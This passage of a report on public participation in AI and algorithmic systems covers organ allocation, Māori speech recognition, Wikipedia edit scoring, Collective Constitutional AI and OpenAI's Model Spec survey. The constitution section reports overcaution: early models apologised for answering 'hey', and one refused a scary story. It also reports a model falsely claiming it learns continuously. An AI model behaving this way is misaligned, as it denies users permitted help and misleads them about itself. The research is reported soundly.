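The participants were also mostly insiders. About 65 percent (roughly 280 people) worked in transplant hospitals, 10 percent (about 43) were in the patient group, which included recipients and their families, and 1 percent (about 4) were members of the general public or others. Larkin showed the results both as they stood and with six groups counted equally, and reminded the committee that this was not an opinion survey. The committee still decided which weights to test.

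In 2024 the committees were still working on the new system, according to SRTR, the registry that runs the simulations. By then the OPTN's board had told the committees to consider how each design would affect the number of organs that hospitals use. It is unclear whether the OPTN has since adopted a final version for kidneys.

### When officials skip the list

In 2025 a New York Times investigation, also published in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Organ transplant system ‘in chaos’ as waiting lists are ignored*, found that officials had skipped patients on the lists in nearly 20 percent of transplants from dead donors in 2024. That figure, which covers all organs, was six times as high as a few years earlier. Procurement organisations, the non-profits that recover organs, usually skipped patients by using an "open offer", which lets a chosen hospital give the organ to any of its patients.

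Marcus Edsall-Parr, 15, was the kind of patient the 2014 rules were meant to help. His antibodies would have attacked almost any kidney, and he had waited nearly a decade. In spring 2024 he was first on the list for an excellent kidney. After another patient's operation fell through, the procurement organisation gave the hospital that already had the kidney an open offer. The kidney went to a man who was 3,557 places further down the list and had waited less than six months.

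Procurement organisations say they skip patients to save organs that would otherwise go to waste. Hospitals turn down many offers, and a kidney deteriorates while staff work through the list. Their complaint about delays has some basis, since the National Academies report that for 14 to 20 percent of the kidneys transplanted between 2008 and 2015, at least one earlier offer went to a patient who had already died. But 37 percent of the kidneys allocated out of order in 2024 were of above-average quality, and the share of organs thrown away rose as skipping became more common. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser also cites an unreleased expert report that found no evidence that skipping patients reduces waste.

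Skipping the list affects the publicly negotiated agreement as well as individual patients. Hospitals with open offers often choose healthier people, partly because regulators and insurers judge hospitals on how many patients survive the first year. This may add life-years, but it moves the system, without a forecast or a hearing, towards the priorities that patients opposed in Dallas. It also works against progress in reducing racial disparities. White patients made up 39 percent of people on the lists in 2024, but received 46 percent of transplants overall and 50 percent of those where officials skipped someone.

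A negotiated rule still has value when officials break it a fifth of the time. Officials still follow it in the other four fifths of cases, and outsiders can measure departures against it, which is how reporters could count them. But its value depends on somebody acting on the count. The committee that reviews skipped patients closed more than 99.5 percent of cases without action, and many of its members came from the hospitals and procurement organisations under review. The federal agency in charge ordered stricter oversight after seeing the reporters' findings. Patients could do little to enforce the rule themselves, because hospitals rarely told them where they stood on a list and they had no way of knowing when they were skipped.

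## Communities that supply and control the data

Kidney patients could comment on the allocation formula, but its designers already had the medical records they needed. Communities are in a stronger position when they hold data that developers lack, such as recordings of a language that few people speak. They can set terms for handing it over, and it can make the system more accurate, as new data did in the property tax case.

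Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster that belongs to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand, cut the error rate of its speech recognition from 27 to 10 percent using recordings that it largely gathered, labelled and checked itself. Large general models have also improved, and the published tests don't compare the newest of them with Te Hiku's system on equal terms. The case is clearer evidence of community control, because Te Hiku's language experts could and did stop a model with a better score from going into use.

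### How Te Hiku gathered its recordings

Te Hiku began in 1990 as a radio station, and for decades it interviewed elders in te reo Māori, the Māori language. In 2013, elders and other native speakers met to plan its move online. They wanted people to hear the archive, but the big video and audio platforms require users to sign over some rights to what they upload, so Te Hiku built its own platform. It now holds about 1,000 hours of speech from native speakers, some of them born in the late 19th century, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*.

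Staff found that transcribing the archive by hand took too long. In 2018 they won funding to teach computers the language, as Te Hiku Media's *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022) recounts. They first explained the project to elders and asked them to read phrases aloud at the station. In the public campaign that followed, more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases in 10 days, producing more than 300 hours of speech, or about seven minutes per person.

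Te Hiku attributes this response to the trust it had built as a tribal station. A technology company could have paid strangers to read phrases, but it would have had much more trouble obtaining the archive already in the station's care. That archive mattered most for the project's main aim, a system that recognizes how native speakers sound.

### Labelling, and a better score that staff rejected

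Recordings must be transcribed before they can train a speech model. Te Hiku's language experts wrote rules for spelling, numbers and unclear words. One person transcribes each recording, a senior expert reviews the transcript, and the two discuss the difficult passages. Duncan, Leoni and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fit for our purpose, not yours* that even dividing speech into sentences took judgment. Elders speak slowly, and software can mistake a pause for the end of a sentence, so people marked where each thought ended.

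The usual measure of performance is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words in the correct transcript

If a model gets two words wrong, drops one and adds one in a 40-word passage, its word error rate is 10 percent. Extra words can push the rate above 100 percent.

Te Hiku's error rate fell from 27 to 10 percent as its training data grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours and its engineers adopted a newer type of model. The published figures don't separate the effects of the two changes. NVIDIA, which supplied the software and chips, reports 92 percent accuracy for te reo Māori and 82 percent for speech that mixes it with English.

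A lower error rate did not always satisfy the experts. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes a new version that had a lower error rate and no longer lost text when the speaker changed. But people in the far north often pronounce "wh" as "h", saying "hakarongo" for "whakarongo" (to listen), though everyone spells it with "wh". Earlier models had handled this correctly. The new one sometimes spelled words as they were pronounced, turning "whakamua" (forward) into "haka mua", which is gibberish.

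The experts treated this as a reason to hold the model back, because it failed the people it was built for. They were willing to release it with a second new fault, a confusion between two words that mark tense, because either word left the sentence grammatical. The engineers suspected that 930 hours of added English had trained the model to write "h" whenever the audio contained that sound. They added about 90 hours of community recordings with many regional accents and more than 500 hours of artificial speech that switched between languages. This largely fixed the problem, and the error rate fell further.

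The delay therefore did not reduce the model's final measured accuracy. The outcome also depended on who had the authority to decide, since an outside developer could have heard the same complaint from the same experts and released the model anyway.

### Whose speech the test measures

Te Hiku also built its own test, Te Taumata, because it considered the standard one, FLEURS, poor. In FLEURS, a public test of 102 languages, people read out translated sentences from English Wikipedia. Duncan and colleagues marked the Māori part as they would mark a student's work, and found beginners' grammar, misspellings and readers who did not say what was written. In a sentence about heavy traffic, for example, the translator had used a word that means physically or emotionally heavy.

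| | Te Taumata | FLEURS (Māori) |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 37 | 4, two with poor pronunciation |
| Different sentences | 4,588 | 421 |
| Different words | 6,402 | 2,033 |
| Type of speech | Mostly interviews and conversation | Sentences read aloud |

Te Taumata has separate parts for different kinds of speaker. Te Hiku considers the part with four native speakers born before 1930 the most important. As Te Hiku's model improved on these elders' speech, its results on FLEURS got worse. Engineers guided by FLEURS would have rejected the changes Te Hiku most wanted.

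Te Hiku's results also got slightly worse for younger first-language speakers and for bilingual speech, which it considered acceptable. Yet Te Hiku says that younger speakers and people who learned the language later are the largest groups and the most likely to use the technology. Favouring elders' speech makes sense for an organisation that wants learners to imitate it, but someone who only wants a phone to understand them might have chosen differently. Te Taumata is also weighted towards the dialect of the far north and has more men than women.

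### How general models compare

General models used to have very little success with Māori, but they are now much better. In *BuzzASR*, Singh, Yadavalli and colleagues (2026) tested speech models that anyone can download and also fine-tuned OpenAI's Whisper, training it further on one language at a time.

| System | Māori word error rate | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3 | 40.1% | Public test recordings |
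| Meta's MMS | 25.1% | Public test recordings |
| Omnilingual, 7B version | 22.4% | Public test recordings |
| Whisper, fine-tuned on Māori | 19.7% | Public test recordings |
| Te Hiku | 10% | Te Taumata |

The last row can't be ranked against the others because Te Hiku's model was not in the *BuzzASR* comparison, and Te Hiku doesn't give outsiders access to Te Taumata, to protect the community's control of it. Te Hiku's test and much of its training data also come from the same archive, which probably helps its model. Singh and colleagues measured this kind of advantage in 17 languages. Models trained only on FLEURS beat models trained on a wider mix by a factor of 1.33 when tested on FLEURS, but lost by a factor of 1.15 on recordings from another source.

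Commercial systems may be further ahead. ElevenLabs' *Free Maori Speech to Text Transcription* advertises a word error rate of 3.1 percent on FLEURS, though it is unclear whether that figure is for Māori or the whole product. Even a Māori figure would only measure how well the product transcribes four people reading translated sentences, which is not the task Te Hiku set itself.

Fine-tuning on public data halved Whisper's error rate for Māori, even though FLEURS has only about 10 hours of training speech per language. This supports the claim that a small amount of data in the right language can greatly improve accuracy. It also weakens any claim that community control raises accuracy, because the researchers used public data and no Māori organisation directed the work. Te Hiku ran a similar experiment with its own recordings. According to Best of AI's *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study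 in colonisation*, a summary of Te Hiku's account, the fine-tuned Whisper did significantly better than the original, but Te Hiku said it would not deploy such a model because of how OpenAI had obtained its data.

Better data explains the accuracy, and whoever controls the data decides what it is used for. Even if a general model matched Te Hiku's on every recording, the tribes would still want to decide which dialects it must handle, when it is ready and who may profit from it. A company can invite a community body to help with some of this. Google still decides what its maps do, but it worked with the Māori Language Commission to improve how they pronounce place names, as Tukaki (2026) reports in *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy*.

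### A licence based on guardianship

Te Hiku describes itself as the guardian of its recordings, not their owner. Its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship, bases its conditions of use on that idea. Under the version for its language software, the *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, users remain the guardians of anything they submit and decide whether Te Hiku may use it to improve the service.

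Anyone who wants access to the data must sign a binding agreement. It prohibits surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data, building collections of Māori text or speech, and anything else that conflicts with Māori control of Māori data (Kukutai, 2024, *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*). Partners can also attach terms. When New Zealand's public broadcaster shared recordings with Te Hiku in 2024, the conditions ruled out financial gain and called for a review of whether the tools now handled dialects and old names better (RNZ, 2024, *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools*).

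A contract binds only the people who sign it. New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty, and its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy rights, so Kukutai concludes that communities may be the best defence against misuse. Companies can also find recordings elsewhere. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of te reo Māori. The te reo Māori audio alone was more than three times as much as Te Hiku had when it built its first model.

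The licence also has drawbacks for Māori speakers. If 10 hours of flawed recordings can halve Whisper's error rate, 5,000 carefully checked hours would probably help it far more, and many people will use whatever speech recognition comes with their phone. Without good data, general models are left to learn from poorer sources, including the mistakes Te Hiku found in FLEURS. Te Hiku responds that most Indigenous people lack the money and computers to profit from open data, so opening it would mainly benefit outsiders. That is plausible for companies that sell speech recognition, but less convincing for learners, who would gain from a better free tool whoever made it.

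Exercising control can also take a lot of staff time and computing power. Te Hiku's small team can't answer every request about the licence, so it prioritises Indigenous groups. Another Māori project, led by the computer scientist Te Taka Keegan, made an artificial voice that speaks in a regional dialect. Keegan wants each tribe to be able to have its own voice, 1News reported in *'What is real?'* (2025). He has not released the model publicly, and is discussing with three tribes how they could become its guardians. For now it runs on computing power that a Wellington company donated for a year, according to *Maori text to speech model spurns big tech's values* (2026).

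### Open translation for African languages

Masakhane, a network of volunteer researchers, takes a more open approach to African languages by sharing its code and results publicly and inviting people without formal training in machine learning to take part. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto et al., 2020) reports that the network produced translation benchmarks for more than 30 African languages, and that native speakers judged the translations for about a third of them.

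Those human judgments matter because automatic scores are easy to misread. The standard score counts how many short sequences of words a machine's translation shares with a human one. Much of Masakhane's early training text came from Jehovah's Witness publications, so a model could score well on similar religious text and still translate a news report badly, which a speaker of the language would notice at once.

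Masakhane researchers later dealt with this by having people translate news. *A Few Thousand Translations Go a Long Way!* (Adelani et al., 2022) covered 16 African languages, eight of which had not been in any existing test. It found that the best method was to fine-tune a large general model on a small number of high-quality translations. A group of volunteers can translate a few thousand sentences, and those translations make a company's model far more useful, so communities have less reason to see general models as competition.

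General speech recognition models still perform unevenly across languages. In the *BuzzASR* tests, Whisper's word error rate for Hausa was 89 percent, and fine-tuning cut it to 18 percent. For Yoruba, the best open model still had an error rate of 50 percent.

### Wikipedia editors and the labels behind edit scores

Language communities supply words that developers don't know, and Wikipedia's volunteers supply judgments about which edits are bad. In 2015 the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, launched ORES, a service that scores edits so that volunteers can check the suspicious ones first. Editors labelled samples of edits to train it, judging separately whether each edit did damage and whether its author meant well (Halfaker and Geiger, 2020). The separate judgments let volunteers help a clumsy beginner and block a vandal.

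Editors also found faults that the developers could not have seen in the scores. On the Italian Wikipedia, volunteers kept a list of good edits that ORES had flagged, and noticed that many of these edits corrected forms of the verb "to have". The developers had put "ha" on a list of informal words because it is laughter in English, but it means "has" in Italian. The problem was obvious to Italian speakers, and the developers fixed it.

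When editors disagree about how to label an edit, ordinary labelling campaigns tend to settle on one answer and discard the disagreement. Kuo, Halfaker and colleagues (2024) built a tool called Wikibench to preserve it. Each editor gives a personal label, and the group then discusses a shared label on a page where others can read and reopen the discussion. In a field study, the resulting test data recorded where editors agreed, were split or were unsure. Editors also used Wikibench to refine the label definitions and decide which edits belonged in the test.

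If editors are evenly split on an edit, a model that disagrees with their shared label hasn't clearly made a mistake, but a test with a single answer per edit would count it as one. Discussing labels takes time, so a group can label far fewer edits this way. Discussion also favours editors who enjoy arguing about edits, who may not be typical of the volunteers and are even less typical of the newcomers whose work the software judges.

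Many projects lose detail that participants provide. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports interviews with 18 people who organise participation in machine learning. The interviewees struggled to fit what participants told them into the rigid formats the software required, and found it much easier to involve a system's users than the people it affects. One said a project on medical diagnosis was nowhere near involving patients.

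### Recording killings of women

Activists in Latin America and the United States search the news every day for killings of women, because official records are often incomplete or missing. The work is slow and distressing. *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* (Suresh et al., 2022) describes work with such activists on a model that picks out news articles likely to describe feminicide, the killing of women and girls because of their gender.

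The groups mainly influenced what the model was trained to find. Which deaths count as feminicide is partly a political question, and activists disagree about it. A group that records killings of Indigenous women, for instance, needs different articles from one that records Black women killed by police. Both kinds of case are rare in a general collection of news, so a model trained to do well on the average article could have high measured accuracy and still miss most of what either group was looking for.

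Suresh and colleagues responded by building models for particular groups instead of one for everyone. They and the activists went through the articles a model got wrong, collected more examples of those kinds, and reconsidered the definitions along the way. Activists also judged the results themselves, since a statistical score could not show whether the articles were useful to them.

Specialised models have less training data, and a small test set makes it hard to tell whether one model is better than another or scored higher by chance. Even with more data, the model can find only deaths that a newspaper has reported, and newspapers may ignore the women whose deaths activists most want to record. Those cases still require local knowledge, and the activists, not the model, decide which deaths enter the record.

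## Language models trained on principles written by the public

Activists who record feminicide could say which news articles they needed, but a general-purpose chatbot has no single task or affected community, so it is much harder to say who should decide how it behaves. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to write and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on those principles. They also trained a second model that differed only in using principles chosen by experts, which allowed a rare controlled comparison.

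The two models performed equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's principles showed slightly less social bias. But nobody measured how closely either model followed its principles, and the developers kept control of most decisions.

### From public statements to a constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a method called Constitutional AI. Developers write a list of principles, known as a constitution, mostly in the form "Choose the response that is more X." A grader model picks which of two answers to a prompt better fits a principle, and training steers the final model towards such answers. Anthropic's employees had written the constitution that Claude used at the time. Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* presents the experiment as part of its Alignment Assemblies, a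 series of trials that give the public a say over AI.

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 people to match the US adult population in age, gender, income and geography, but its tools did not allow matching by race. Participants also had to have recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it, because people in unscreened pilots had submitted confused or off-topic statements. This screening probably tilted the panel towards people who were already interested in generative AI. The researchers assumed it would not bias the sample much, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than having read about generative AI and discussed it.

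Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. To reduce duplicates and nonsense, the organisers required 30 votes before anyone could add a statement. The public submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After moderation, 275 statements remained.

Polis sorted the voters into two groups according to how they voted. The researchers then scored each statement by its group-aware consensus:

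consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

If 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other agree with a statement, its score is 0.72. If 95 and 40 percent agree, its score is only 0.38. Multiplying the percentages, regardless of group size, stops a large group from simply outvoting a small one, as long as the small group votes distinctively enough for the software to detect it.

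The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement with 90 and 80 percent support would have narrowly missed it. More than half of the statements scored below the cut-off, including a proposal to put the common good before individual rights and another to put individual liberty before collective welfare. The remaining principles were therefore the least controversial, such as being respectful and telling the truth.

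Researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, they combined three statements about racism and sexism into one principle. The finished constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's. About half of its concepts also appeared in Anthropic's, but it put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for disabled people.

Some of the overlap came from the organisers, who had started the vote with 21 example statements. Seven of these were based on Anthropic's constitution, and at least five of the seven appear almost unchanged in the public one. Huang and colleagues think the examples made little difference to the outcome, and participants did vote for them. An example about respecting non-Western perspectives has no counterpart in the public constitution, although Anthropic's has four principles on this. Only people in the United States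 could vote, although people elsewhere also use chatbots.

### How the two models scored

Both models had the same pre-training data, human feedback on helpfulness, training prompts, settings and random seeds. The human ratings below are Elo scores. The researchers calculated them from raters' choices between pairs of models and set the score of an existing model, Claude Instant 1.2, at zero.

| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
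|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| BBQ (social bias) | Less biased in all nine categories | More biased in all nine |

The harmlessness result is less clear than the others. Huang and colleagues label it "harmfulness" in their table but discuss it as harmlessness. If the discussion is right, raters found the public's model slightly less safe. The gap was 22 points, which on the usual Elo scale means that raters would prefer the higher-scoring model about 53 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues call the gap "only just statistically significant", while Anthropic's own account of the experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI*, reports no significant difference.

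BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information. A passage might mention a young and an old colleague and ask which of them is bad with computers, when the only correct answer is that it's impossible to tell. Anthropic called the difference in bias clear but small, and suggested that the principle on disability might explain why bias fell especially far in that category. The researchers compared only one model for each constitution, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training. The results in the nine categories aren't independent confirmations, because they all come from the same pair of models.

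### What the equal scores can show

Equal scores on MMLU and GSM8K are to be expected, because language models get most of their knowledge and mathematical ability from pre-training, which was identical for both models. The public's principles concerned conduct, and a model can become friendlier or more impartial without getting worse at arithmetic. The scores do show that training on the public's principles did not damage these abilities. They are weak evidence about the effects of choices that take information away from a model, such as removing a variable.

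A model that ignored its constitution might have achieved the same scores. Two of the researchers wrote prompts intended to bring out differences in behaviour. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other declined to take a view. The public's model also refused to tell "a very scary story about death", apparently because one principle favoured the response that was "least scary". When asked whether it could learn new things, it replied that it was designed to learn continuously, although its training had ended. The public had asked for both honesty and signs of "learning from mistakes". The researchers had not decided what should happen when principles conflict, so they left that to the model.

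Another test compared the models' answers to opinion polls with those of the American public. The public's model was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative across the political spectrum, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. A model can follow people's rules without sharing their opinions, and participants may have wanted this one to decline, since they had voted for impartiality.

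*SpecEval* (2025) tested more directly how closely 16 models followed their developers' published principles. The best Anthropic model averaged 84 percent on Claude's constitution, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79 percent on OpenAI's rules. Full control over a constitution's wording would therefore not have given people full control over how such models behaved.

### What the developers decided

Participants decided which statements to propose and how to vote on them. Besides screening the participants and merging and rewording their statements, the organisers decided:

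- Whose views to seek. They considered recruiting through groups such as Black in AI, but chose a general sample of Americans.
- Which proposals were eligible. The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the statements. It removed one that would have barred people with a criminal record from using AI, for example, because the exercise covered only principles for the model's behaviour.
- Which prompts to train on. They used the same prompts for both models, which Anthropic later called "likely a mistake" because some of the public's principles may have had little relevance to them.
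- How to balance harmlessness against helpfulness. Early versions of both models were so cautious that they could answer "hey" with an apology for being inappropriate and harmful. The team fixed this by giving harmlessness less weight in training.

That last adjustment may have affected users more than many of the principles did, but no participant voted on it. The adjustment would have been hard to explain in a short online survey, but the organisers could have shown people a cautious model and a more forthcoming one and asked which they preferred. Anthropic doubted that the team could have trained the models without close help from the inventors of Constitutional AI, so a community group would have struggled to run the experiment alone.

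In its model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, Anthropic reported that it had added one principle from this research, on disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. All of them could read English, and roughly a third lived in the United States. Participants ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices, without reading the Spec. This avoided asking them to vote on abstractions like "be respectful".

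The model GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time, and most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. This figure may overstate support for the Spec itself. OpenAI acknowledges that it had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data, which probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec.

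Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI staff reviewed. *Collective alignment* (2025), a summary of the announcement by the consultancy OwnYourAI, reports that one adopted change clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience, including content about a specific politician or party. OpenAI did not adopt two larger requests. Many participants wanted political content tailored to particular people, which OpenAI considered too risky because it could enable mass manipulation. A large share also supported erotica for adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had better safeguards.

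There are good reasons for caution about both, since participants had judged single answers without considering what would happen if millions of people used the same feature. But OpenAI's later decisions about erotica suggest that the survey did little to constrain the company. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that verified adults would soon be able to generate erotica (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*). By March 2026 the company was retreating from adult content to concentrate on business tools and revenue, according to Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026).

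The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* states that humanity should control how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped. In practice, OpenAI's staff control the document. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change and that a group drawn from across the company approves the final version. Public feedback has led to many changes, but the public's role is still consultative.

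OpenAI has also made its participants' views easier for outsiders to use. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) provides about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 prompts, most of them contested questions. The full version keeps criteria that conflict, while a shorter one keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria per prompt. In a follow-up, 982 people preferred the answer that scored higher on these criteria a little over 60 percent of the time, whereas guessing would predict their choice 50 percent of the time. Researchers can use the data to show where a model departs from what participants wanted, though OpenAI has no obligation to act on the results.

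*Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* describes another public dataset, in which people in five countries made 233,319 comparisons between AI responses. The dataset is meant to help developers train models for people with different preferences. Developers who use it still have to decide whose preferences a given model should follow.

### Too many communities for one model

One CoVal prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted an answer without moral commentary, and others wanted it to cover patriarchal power and the drawbacks for women. Probably few of them had lived in rural Senegal. A larger international survey would include more Senegalese people, but they would still be a tiny share of participants.

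Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) argue in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that general-purpose models have a "participatory ceiling". People contribute most when they can draw on knowledge of their own circumstances. A teacher can say a lot about the risks of an AI tutor in her classroom, but has no special insight into whether a chatbot should value respect above clear intentions. A general-purpose model also affects so many communities that no single one can shape it much. The companies that own these models have little reason to share control, particularly if they aren't legally liable for the harm their products cause.

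Suresh and colleagues don't want to abandon participation in the general model, which they call the foundation. They propose adding two layers on top of it, where people can have more power:

- The "subfloor" serves one field, such as health care or journalism. Non-profits, unions or local governments would own its shared data, adapted models, tests and rules.
- The "surface" is a particular tool in a particular place. The people it affects could help to design it or refuse it.

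In one hypothetical case, hospitals want software that transcribes conversations between doctors and patients. Patient groups pool recordings of dialects and accents that general models handle badly, and identify the errors that would be most dangerous for their members. They use this material to adapt and test a shared speech model. Each hospital's patients and staff then decide whether they want the software, without repeating the technical work.

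Te Hiku Media's community-controlled speech recognition already resembles a subfloor, but Te Hiku had an archive, engineers and funding. Most patient groups have none of these, and a company could change or withdraw the general model their work depends on. Suresh and colleagues also acknowledge that an adapted model inherits the biases of the model it came from.

The added layers also would not help people who use a general chatbot directly. Someone who asks ChatGPT about an election is subject to OpenAI's rules for political content, with no hospital or union as an intermediary. Those rules affect all users, so a broad public vote makes more sense for them than for the details of a medical tool. But such a vote would give the public decision power only if the company had to follow the result.

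## How participation changes the time and cost of a project

Participation adds time and cost to almost any project. For example, writing a chatbot's principles with 1,000 members of the public takes longer than leaving the job to employees. Participation can save both time and money if it stops people from rejecting the system after launch, but it doesn't always prevent rejection. Boston's school district heard from thousands of parents before it approved new school start times in December 2017, and it withdrew the plan 16 days later. San Francisco changed its start times in 2021, surveyed families the following year, and kept nearly all of the new schedule. The two cases suggest that the size of the changes, and whether people can see them in time to object, matter more than the number of people consulted.

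### What organisers pay for

Organisers have to find participants, often pay them, translate for them and teach them how the system works. Staff prepare material, run sessions and reply to what people said. If the input changes anything, developers also have to redesign and retest the system.

| Process | Participants | Duration | Known spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge's assembly on police technology | 40 | Four Saturdays, ending about four months after the council ordered it | Up to $40,000 in payments to members |
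| British juries on explaining AI decisions | 36 | Five days for each jury | £18,000 in payments to members |
| Amsterdam's camera vehicle | Panel of 15, plus a survey and a focus group | Several sessions, which added months to the project | €30,000 set aside |

Besides paying the members in Cambridge and Britain, organisers had to cover the cost of recruiting and supporting them. Staff time can easily cost more than payments to participants, as when researchers spent a year on the food-matching algorithm. Full costs are hard to establish because agencies such as Allegheny County don't always list spending on public engagement separately.

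### Why agencies leave affected people out

Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, asked staff at US public agencies how they decide to build or buy AI tools. The researchers contacted 19 agencies, three of which took part, and interviewed 16 people for 90 minutes each: six agency leaders, six people who develop or evaluate tools, and four frontline workers or their managers.

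Several staff wanted to involve the communities they served, but most had little or no contact with them. They didn't know whom to approach, how to pay people or how much of their time to ask for. One manager pointed out that her agency would need to hold sessions in the evening or at weekends, because working people can't attend during office hours. Staff also had no formal incentive to solve these problems.

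Participation also faced obstacles besides money and scheduling. One employee had often seen well-meaning analysts fail to understand what residents were telling them, and a leader had watched people without technical training sit through meetings they couldn't follow. Another employee said that letting a community determine the shape of a predictive model "still feels a little foreign" in government. A bigger budget wouldn't make officials willing to give up decision-making power, though it would pay for evening sessions.

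One of the three agencies did get feedback on ethics from an outside committee that included parent advocates and people who had been in foster care. Agencies that agree to an interview about their AI decisions are probably more open than most, so the other 16 may well involve people even less.

### When a slower project finishes sooner

A simple model can compare the cost of delay with the cost of having to start again. Suppose a project takes b months, and people reject the result after launch with probability r. The team then starts again, and repeats this until a version lasts. It needs 1/(1 − r) attempts on average, so:

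expected time = b/(1 − r)

If b is 12 and r is 0.4, then out of 100 projects, 40 need a second attempt, 16 need a third, and so on. The average is about 1.67 attempts, or 20 months. If participation adds six months to each attempt and cuts the probability of rejection to 0.1, the expected time is 18/0.9, which is also 20 months. Other invented numbers give different answers:

| Months to build | Rejection without participation | Rejection with participation (adds 6 months) | Expected months without | Expected months with |
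|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40% | 10% | 20 | 20 |
| 12 | 40% | 30% | 20 | 25.7 |
| 12 | 20% | 10% | 15 | 20 |
| 24 | 40% | 10% | 40 | 33.3 |
| 3 | 40% | 10% | 5 | 10 |

In general, participation saves time if the months it adds to each attempt are fewer than:

b × (r₀ − r₁)/(1 − r₀)

Here r₀ is the probability of rejection without participation and r₁ is the probability with it. For a 12-month project, cutting the risk of rejection from 40 to 10 percent justifies up to six months of participation, but cutting it from 40 to 30 percent justifies only two. Long projects can justify more participation because each failure wastes more work.

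An agency might still prefer the participatory route when the expected times are equal. In the first row, that route has a 10 percent chance of at least one public failure, compared with 40 percent for the alternative. The model also leaves out any harm a system does before people reject it.

A more serious limitation is that the model restarts every rejected project, including those that should be abandoned. Amsterdam's welfare council wanted the city to abandon its screening model, but the city kept developing it. Another attempt at a project that shouldn't exist only adds to the waste, so the best time to consult people is before building starts. A three-month consultation before a 12-month build would save time on average if it stopped more than one project in four, and those projects would otherwise have gone ahead and failed.

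Nobody knows the true values of r₀ and r₁, and they surely differ between projects. Boston gives some idea of what can determine them.

### Boston's bus routes and school start times

In 2017 Boston Public Schools held a contest for an algorithm to plan its school bus routes, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. Planning the routes by hand had taken 10 people more than 3,000 hours, according to INFORMS's *2019 Edelman Finalist Boston Public Schools* (2019). The algorithm took about 30 minutes. The district adopted the algorithm's plan, cut close to 50 routes and saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year, according to law professor Ellen Goodman's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* in The Regulatory Review (2019).

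The protests were about a different plan by the same team, which set out new start times for the district's 125 schools. One bus can serve several schools if they start at different times, so start times affect how many buses a district needs. Officials wanted to cut costs, start high schools later so that teenagers could sleep longer, get young children home before dark, and share the best times more fairly among racial groups.

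The plan gave new start times to 105 schools, or 84 percent of them (WBUR, 2017). The district said that most students would also be affected. Start times at seventeen elementary schools would have moved by two hours or more (*5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered*, 2017). A single mother told a meeting that her five-year-old would start at 7:15 instead of 9:30 and finish at 1:15, so she would have to pay for care until 6 p.m. (Dorchester Reporter, 2017).

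The school committee approved the plan on 6 December. More than 8,000 people signed a petition against it, and on 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew it. In a statement published in Universal Hub's *BPS cancels start-time changes*, he accepted that the plan had disrupted families' schedules more than the district intended. By withdrawing it, the district gave up savings of up to $15 million a year, according to The Regulatory Review. Officials at one public meeting had given a lower estimate of $5 million to $10 million for the new routes and times together.

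### What Boston had asked families

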